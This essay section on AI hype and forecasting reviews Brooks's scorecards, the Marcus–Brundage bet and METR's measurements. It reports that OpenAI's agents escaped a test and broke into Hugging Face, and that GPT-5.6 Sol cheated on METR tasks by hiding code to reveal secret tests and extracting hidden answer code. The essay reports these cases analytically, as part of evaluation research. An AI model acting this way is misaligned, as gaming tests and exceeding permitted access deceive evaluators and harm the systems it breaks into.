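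Only 36 percent of the survey's respondents, about 171 people, chose to answer the questions on this theme, and they were probably the ones most bothered by hype. The 79 percent who disagreed that perception matches reality are therefore about 135 people, or 28 percent of the full sample. AAAI also asked how the mismatch was hindering research, which assumes that it was. It didn't ask whether perception was too high or too low, so the 79 percent could include people who thought the public underrated AI, though most probably meant that perception was too high, as Brooks concludes.

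Respondents supported every proposed remedy. Support was 87 percent for educating the public about the variety of AI methods, 78 percent for fact-checking, 74 percent for public debates, and 61 percent for a yearly rating of how mature the technology is. The chapter reports 59 percent support for a repository of predictions that people could check later, but it divides this into 40 percent who agreed and 29 percent who strongly agreed, which add up to 69. At least one of the three figures is wrong, though a majority was in favour either way.

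### Recurring errors of reasoning

Brooks and the computer scientist Melanie Mitchell think people overestimate AI largely because they keep making the same few mistakes. In a 2017 essay, *The Seven Deadly Sins of AI Predictions*, Brooks described how people confuse performance with competence. Someone who can tell you that a photograph shows people playing frisbee also knows what shape a frisbee is and whether you can eat one. When a program labelled the photograph correctly, people assumed it knew these things too, but in 2017 it didn't.

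Mitchell's 2021 paper *Why AI Is Harder Than We Think* describes four fallacies. People treat success at a narrow task as a first step towards general intelligence, which she compares to claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree made progress towards the moon. They assume whatever is easy for a person is easy for a machine. They give programs and datasets flattering names, such as calling a dataset a test of "reading comprehension". And they assume intelligence is all in the brain, so a machine could have it without a body.

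The point about easy and hard tasks has held up best. In 2026, AI systems proved theorems that mathematicians had failed to prove for decades. That same year, Brooks wrote in *House Cleaning My January 1, 2018 Predictions* that he had seen no plausible demonstration of a robot carrying a package from a van to the inside of a front door.

Mitchell's point about bodies looks weaker, since the systems that proved those theorems had no bodies. She could reply that they learned from text written by people with bodies. That may be true, but it wouldn't help a forecaster who had expected the lack of a body to slow progress in mathematics. The frisbee example is out of date too, because a current model that can label the photograph can also answer the other questions.

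An argument that contains a fallacy doesn't support its conclusion, but the conclusion may still be true. In 2018 it would have been a mistake to infer, just because a program could predict the next word, that similar programs would one day write software, even though they now do.

### Rejecting the name

Emily Bender and the sociologist Alex Hanna think the trouble starts with the term "AI". Their 2025 book *The AI Con* calls it a marketing term that helps a few companies get rich. According to Guillaud's review of the book, *IA, la grande escroquerie* (2025), they point out that calculators are much better than people at arithmetic, yet nobody sells them as AI. El País' *Emily Bender y Alex Hanna* (2026) reports that they prefer to speak of machines that generate synthetic content.

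Some critics argue that the name "AI" lumps together unrelated programs. Bender lists systems that predict the shapes of proteins, play Go, transcribe speech and match photographs of faces. Engineers built each one for its own purpose, but the shared name can make them seem like a single system able to learn almost anything. The critics also argue that fluent text misleads readers. Bender told El País that readers understand a text by working out what its writer must have meant. They do this by reflex, so they imagine a mind behind any fluent text.

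The first argument holds for Go and proteins but is much weaker for language models, since one model can translate, write code and play unfamiliar games. The second may help explain why interrogators so often took GPT-4.5 for a human, but it can't explain a valid proof in Lean, because a computer checks the proof, whatever readers imagine about who wrote it.

In a September 2026 essay for MIT Technology Review, Bender and the computer scientist Timnit Gebru applied their view to that summer's news. The essay's Turkish translation, *Bu yazın yapay zekâ abartısına aldanmayın*, cites security experts who blamed the Hugging Face break-in on OpenAI's negligence rather than on runaway models. It also cites mathematicians who were at first stunned by OpenAI's results but later found them less new than they had seemed. Gebru and Bender argue that companies concentrate on programming and mathematics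 partly because people can check the answers, which makes it easier to tune a model for those fields.

The last point is sound, and METR's later results support it. Negligence is only a partial explanation. Poor security may explain how OpenAI's agents got out of their test, but the agents still had to be capable of breaking into another company. The essay appeared before five physicists accepted OpenAI's Yang–Mills proof. Those physicists agreed that the proof gave too little credit to earlier work, so the essay's complaint about credit still holds. By November, the evidence contradicted any September conclusion that the results were mostly marketing.

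Some critics of hype want to keep the term "artificial intelligence." Obsolete's *In Defense of "Artificial Intelligence"*, an extract from a 2026 book on the AI industry, argues that the term accurately describes what the field's founders were trying to build, whether or not anyone has built it. It favors asking what AI can do and how quickly that is changing. The alternative term "synthetic content" doesn't help answer either question, because it applies equally to a bad poem and a correct proof. But Bender also asks anyone who discusses AI to define the term for their purpose, and forecasters can do that whatever they call the technology.

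### Separating ability from adoption

Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor accept that AI is improving but expect its effects to arrive much more slowly. In their 2025 essay *AI as Normal Technology*, they distinguish between inventing new methods, developing products, and the slow process in which organisations change how they work. They compare AI with electricity. Factory owners gained little from swapping a steam engine for an electric motor until they rearranged the whole factory around electric power, which took decades.

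In *Predictions Scorecard, 2026 January 01*, Brooks (2026) draws a similar distinction between the speeds of research, hype, large-scale deployment and economic change, and argues that people go wrong by assuming they are all the same. His main example is Waymo's driverless taxis. On 20 December 2025, a power cut in San Francisco put out the traffic lights, and stationary Waymos blocked busy junctions. Waymo explained that its cars sometimes ask a person to confirm what to do at a dark signal, and that the outage had created a backlog of requests. Passengers could easily have ridden in the cars for months without knowing how much the service depended on this help.

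The record up to late 2026 mostly supports Narayanan and Kapoor. Radiologists kept their jobs even though programs learned to read scans, and many companies that tried AI tools struggled to fit them into their work. But limited ability may explain some of what looks like slow adoption. *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong* (Naam, November 2026) compared popular forecasts with data on how OpenAI and Google use AI internally. The tasks that AI could complete there were much shorter than the forecasts implied. These companies have strong reasons to adopt AI quickly, so reluctant customers can't explain the gap.

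AI could also matter before most firms adopt it. If a model speeds up AI research, only AI companies have to adopt it. In a study mentioned in Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), METR claimed that AI might be doubling the pace of progress at Anthropic. METR heavily redacted the published study, so outsiders can't check much of it. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face even though no customer had adopted them. Narayanan and Kapoor's forecast covers decades, so eighteen months is too short to test it.

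### The case against dismissing the hype

Geoffrey Hinton thinks AI is advancing much faster than most people realise. He left Google in May 2023 to speak freely about the dangers of AI. He had thought machines would surpass human intelligence in 30 to 50 years or more, but that spring he changed his estimate to 5 to 20 years, "without much confidence".

Hinton's main argument rests on how neural networks share knowledge, not on any company's announcement. Identical copies of a network can each learn from different data and then pool the changes to their connections, so that every copy gains what all the others learned, while people have to pass on knowledge slowly, by talking and writing. He also rejects the idea that language models are mere text predictors, because he thinks a system can't predict the next word really well without some understanding of what came before.

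Samuel Bowman uses the term "underclaiming" for sceptics' habit of citing the failures of older models. The events of 2025 and 2026 support him on how fast AI is improving. Scores on ARC-AGI-3 rose sharply within six months, and AI reached the gold standard at the Mathematical Olympiad sooner than most experts expected. A sceptic who kept relying on those older failures would have missed most of this progress.

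The argument about pooled learning is a reason to think AI could overtake people, but it gives no reason to choose 2030 over 2045. Companies were already training models on many machines at once when GPT-4 still failed at simple sums. Hinton's forecast about radiologists is also a warning, since he understood neural networks better than almost anyone and still misjudged what the job involved. His estimate that AI would overtake people in 5 to 20 years covers 2028 to 2043, so nobody can say yet whether it was right.

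### Brooks's yearly scorecards

On 1 January 2018, Brooks published dated predictions about self-driving cars, AI and robotics, and human spaceflight. He promised to review them every year until 2050, when he will be 95. He predicted that each development would happen by a certain year, no earlier than a certain year, or not in his lifetime. He has not changed the wording, and he marks each prediction as accurate, too pessimistic or too optimistic.

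In his January 2026 review, Brooks wrote that his 2018 predictions had held up well and that he had been a little too optimistic overall, although many readers had thought him very pessimistic at the time. He had predicted that the "next big thing" in AI would arrive between 2023 and 2027, based on a key paper someone had already written. Language models fit this well, and the paper behind them had appeared in June 2017. Brooks admits that he did not foresee that it would be language models and that he was lucky with the date. Some developments he had made no predictions about also surprised him, such as SpaceX's Falcon 9 rocket going from 46 launches to 582 in eight years.

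In mid-2026 he marked seven more predictions early, including some for 2028. In one, he had predicted that driverless taxis would not operate in 50 of the 100 biggest American cities before 2028. He had meant cars with no human help, but he also counted Waymo's remotely assisted cars. Although this made the prediction easier to refute, he still expects it to hold. Waymo served five major cities in 2025 and planned to reach ten in 2026, so it would have to grow fivefold in 2027 to reach 50.

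In other cases the flexibility works in Brooks's favour. He had also predicted that no major city would have a driverless taxi service with free choice of pick-up and drop-off points before 2032, even in part of the city. Many of Waymo's passengers would say they already have one. Brooks uses the category "hemming and hawing" for something that looks like the promised achievement but isn't quite. He wants to count these predictions as accurate because people still help the cars. That is a reasonable reading of what companies promised in 2018, but Brooks is judging his own predictions, and someone else might have scored them differently.

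"No earlier than" predictions are also easy to get right by being cautious. If Brooks says that robots won't deliver packages into houses before 2028 and they arrive in 2060, his prediction still counts as correct. He now considers his predictions of people on Mars no earlier than 2032 and 2036 "wildly optimistic", but he expects to mark them as not wrong. A forecaster who gave a probability for each year would lose points for dates that were much too early as well as much too late.

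Brooks's five newer predictions, for 2026 to 2035, will be harder to score. He predicts that the dexterity of humanoid robots in use will remain "pathetic" compared with human hands, and that competition over language models will mainly be about the mechanisms that control them. He wrote in January that more training doesn't necessarily improve these models, whereas "boxing things in" does. The ARC-AGI-3 results partly support him, because changing the harness greatly raised GPT-6 Astra's score. But Astra also did far better than GPT-5.6 Sol on the same harness, so the model itself mattered too.

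### The Marcus–Brundage bet

On 30 December 2024, Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage, a policy researcher who had recently left OpenAI, bet on whether AI would be able to do at least eight of ten tasks by the end of 2027. If it can, Marcus gives $2,000 to a charity Brundage chooses, and if it can't, Brundage gives $20,000 to one Marcus chooses. *Where will AI be at the end of 2027?* groups the tasks by how good a person would have to be to do them.

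| Human level | Tasks |
|---|---|
| Ordinary adult | Follow a new film and discuss its plot and characters; do the same with a new novel; write short biographies and obituaries without obvious inventions; learn the basics of almost any new video game within hours and solve puzzles in it |
| Expert | Write persuasive legal briefs without invented cases; reliably write more than 10,000 lines of bug-free code from a plain description |
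| Most proficient people | Write Pulitzer-standard books; write Oscar-standard screenplays; make Nobel-standard discoveries; turn proofs from the mathematical literature into a form that a computer can check |

The books, screenplays and discoveries must involve little or no human help. Marcus and Brundage left out robotics and ruled out using ten completely separate systems. A task counts if AI could do it with modest resources, such as $1 million of computing and ten weeks of one person's work, even if nobody has tried. A panel that both men accept will judge the outcome.

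At these odds, Brundage would need to be about 91 percent sure of winning to break even. But both men promised to donate their full amounts whoever wins, so the result mainly decides who picks the charity. Early in 2025, 54 forecasters on the Metaculus question *Who will win the bet between Gary Marcus and Miles Brundage* gave Marcus an 83 percent chance. The site's forecasters also gave AI a 99 percent chance of managing the novels before 2030 and a 90 percent chance of managing the mathematical proofs, so they expected Marcus to win even if AI managed several of the tasks.

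In late 2026 the bet is still open. The six easier tasks aren't enough, so AI must also do at least two of the four hardest. Converting written mathematical proofs into formal ones looks the most achievable of these, since AI companies' models have produced many long proofs in Lean. But Marcus and Brundage later specified that the AI must successfully convert all 20 papers in a test, and the mismatch in OpenAI's Navier–Stokes proof shows that a formal version can differ from the written one. For the task on scientific discoveries, the judges may have to decide whether a theorem counts as one and how much human help went into it.

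Learning new games is among the easier tasks, and Astra's success on ARC-AGI-3 is good evidence about it, although "almost any new video game" covers far more than small grids of coloured cells. In May 2026, Marcus's *Misplaced panic over AI progress* still gave discussing an unseen film as an example of what software tests don't show. Testing this with films released next month would be easy, and the result would be more informative than further argument.

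The bet is useful because a sceptic and an optimist agreed in advance that eight successes would be strong evidence of general intelligence, so neither can now claim that the tasks never mattered. The two men have since clarified some of the tasks, but they did so openly and before the outcome was known. The judges will still have to decide what counts as "engaging" or "Oscar-caliber", so the loser may have grounds to dispute the result.

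### METR's time horizon

METR, the group that investigated the attack on Hugging Face, publishes the best-known independent measure of AI progress. It gives a model more than 100 programming tasks that take people from a few minutes to a day, and records how often the model succeeds at each. It then fits a curve that gives the chance of success for a task that takes a person time *t*:

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t*/*h*)^*β*)

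Here *β* controls how steeply success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the 50 percent time horizon, the value of *t* at which the formula gives one half. The horizon measures how long a person would need for a task. eWeek's *METR Test Finds OpenAI GPT-5.6 Sol’s Long-Task Score Hinges on Scoring Rules* (2026) points out that it is often misread as how long the model can keep working.

*Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026) reports that, by METR's measure, GPT-4 managed tasks of about 4 minutes, GPT-5 about 3 hours and Claude Opus 4.6 about 12 hours. The range for Opus 4.6 was wide, from 5 to 66 hours, because the model had solved some of the hardest tasks and few were left to show where it would fail. David Rein of METR wrote, "When we say the measurement is extremely noisy, we really mean it."

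Marcus objects that succeeding half the time is a low bar. If *β* is 1 in the formula, a model with a 12-hour horizon succeeds 80 percent of the time on 3-hour tasks, and 95 percent of the time only on tasks of 38 minutes or less. An employer who needs reliable work might care only about the 38-minute figure. The horizons for different success rates can still rise together, so Marcus's objection applies more to what a model can do today than to how fast models are improving.

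In June 2026, METR evaluated OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol and found that it cheated more often than any other public model METR had tested with the same kind of harness (METR, 2026). In one task, Sol hid code in its interim submissions to reveal the secret tests. In another, it extracted hidden source code that described the expected answer. Sol's time horizon depended on how METR treated these attempts.

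| Treatment of cheating | Estimated 50% horizon | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Count as failure, METR's usual rule | 11.3 hours | 5 to 40 hours |
| Discard | 71 hours | 13 to 11,400 hours |
| Count as success | Over 270 hours | Beyond the tasks' reliable range |

The estimates differ so much because only the long tasks can show where Sol stops succeeding. If METR counts cheating on those tasks as failure, Sol's success curve falls below 50 percent at shorter task lengths. If it counts cheating as success, the curve hardly falls within the range of the tasks, and METR has to extrapolate far beyond that range. Discarding the cheating attempts left no data for several long tasks, so the interval stretches to more than five years of full-time work.

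Whether a cheating attempt should count as a success or a failure depends on whether Sol could have solved the task honestly. Nobody knows that for each task, and METR didn't treat any of the three figures as a robust measurement. It judged that Sol was not far ahead of other leading models, based on OpenAI's other test scores and the long-term trend. For someone judging how close advanced AI is, the more important lesson may be that a model this capable could not be trusted to do a test as instructed.

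METR is only partly independent. *How do you measure an AI boom?* in The Indian Express reports that METR's money comes mainly from private philanthropies, but that AI companies give it free computing credits. OpenAI's legal and communications staff had to approve the post about Sol. METR says it changed no conclusions at their request, but acknowledges that OpenAI could legally have blocked conclusions based on confidential information. It therefore warns the public not to treat the evaluation as formal oversight.

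Other critics object to the tasks. Witkin, in *Against the METR graph*, argues that they are unrealistic and that METR timed a small, biased sample of people drawn from its own peers. A program can score every task automatically, none involves dealing with other people, and mistakes rarely have serious consequences. METR's own researchers had listed these differences from real work, but many people who shared the graph ignored the differences.

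METR has since tried to fill the gaps. In November 2026, Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues published an update, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, with longer and more open-ended tasks. The length of tasks that models can complete was still growing exponentially. Citing The Information, Faisal (2026) reports in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that this length doubled about every 3.6 months, and that Astra and other recent models can finish tasks that take a person about a working week.

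Models did much worse on tasks that required judgement. METR asked them to design new AI evaluations, and its staff considered none of the designs useful, according to Newsroom America. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Kapoor welcomed the new tasks and said the results didn't surprise him. The results fit the pattern of game-playing systems, which did best where a computer could mark the answer. But two kinds of task are too few to show how large the gap is in research generally.

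METR has also proposed an "expenditure horizon", which, unlike the time horizon, compares what AI and people achieve for the same money. It is the budget at which both produce the same improvement, and below it AI is better value. The Decoder's *METR introduces a new metric* describes a trial on a public contest to train a small language model as quickly as possible. People spent roughly $2,500 for each one percent of extra speed. Six AI models started from an already highly optimised version, with up to $10,000 for each attempt, and their estimated horizons ranged from $0 to $3,300. The apparent gains of two older models turned out to be random noise. These figures are rough, partly because the estimate of human cost drew on interviews with only two contributors.

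### Developers who felt faster

Users' own impressions of AI can be as unreliable as companies' claims. *Measuring the Impact of Early-2025 AI on Experienced Open-Source Developer Productivity*, a METR study by Becker, Rush and colleagues (2025), tested this with 16 programmers and 246 tasks. The programmers had worked on their projects for an average of five years, according to the abstract quoted in Language Log's *The effect of AI tools on coding*. AI use was randomly allowed or forbidden for each task. When it was allowed, the programmers mostly used the code editor Cursor Pro with Anthropic's models.

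The programmers expected AI to cut their time by 24 percent, and afterwards they believed the saving had been 20 percent. But the tasks took 19 percent longer with AI than without it. Outside experts the researchers asked had also expected AI to save a lot of time.

Sceptics often cite this result, but it applies to early-2025 tools and to people working on software they knew very well. The estimate was also uncertain, with the increase in completion time ranging from 2 to 39 percent. METR began a second experiment in August 2025 with 57 programmers, 10 of them from the first study, and more than 800 tasks. In February, METR (2026) reported results that suggested tasks took less time with AI.

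| Group | Estimated change in task time with AI | Confidence interval |
|---|---|---|
| Original study, early 2025 | +19% | +2% to +39% |
| Returning programmers, from August 2025 | −18% | −38% to +9% |
| New programmers, from August 2025 | −4% | −15% to +9% |

Both new intervals include zero, and METR also considers the data unreliable because some programmers refused to take part, not wanting to do half their work without AI. Between 30 and 50 percent of those surveyed said they had held back some tasks to avoid doing them without AI. One said he avoided tasks that would take him 20 hours but take AI only 2. The study therefore missed many of the cases where AI would have helped most, so the real time saving was probably larger. METR had also cut the pay from $150 to $50 an hour, which probably discouraged some people from taking part.

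METR thinks AI was probably speeding programmers up by early 2026, but it can't say by how much. Quoting the 19 percent slowdown from its first study as a fact about today's AI is therefore underclaiming. METR can't rely on programmers' own estimates, because the programmers in that study felt 20 percent faster when they were actually slower. That error is also a reason to doubt programmers who report huge speed-ups. To get a better measurement, METR is considering shorter experiments with higher pay, and experiments in which everyone does the same fixed tasks.

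### What the remedies can fix

People exaggerate partly because they gain from it and partly because they can choose their own definitions. The Marcus–Brundage bet settles the definitions, but only for one group of tasks and two people. Narayanan and Kapoor's distinction between ability and adoption also makes forecasts clearer, because forecasters have to say which they mean. Bender and Hanna's change of name would help less, because a company could exaggerate what a "synthetic content" machine does as easily as what an AI does, and for the same reasons.

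Scorecards give forecasters a reason to be careful, because they expect to publish their mistakes, but so far this works only for volunteers. Brooks has volunteered to keep score until 2050, while most of the executives whose forecasts can move share prices have not volunteered. AAAI's proposed repository would record the executives' predictions whether or not they agreed. It may have been the least popular of the five remedies in the survey, if the 59 percent figure is correct.

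Independent measurement changes incentives more directly than the other responses, because the company selling a model no longer scores it. But the company still controls access to its unreleased models and gains from a high score. The Indian Express reports that OpenAI and Anthropic have competed to outdo each other's time horizons, so METR's graph has become something to advertise. METR defines its measure precisely, but that doesn't settle what counts as AGI.

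Lists of fallacies, public debates and lessons for journalists can protect the people who use them, but they don't change incentives or definitions. A company will keep publishing flattering comparisons as long as enough customers and investors don't use these resources.
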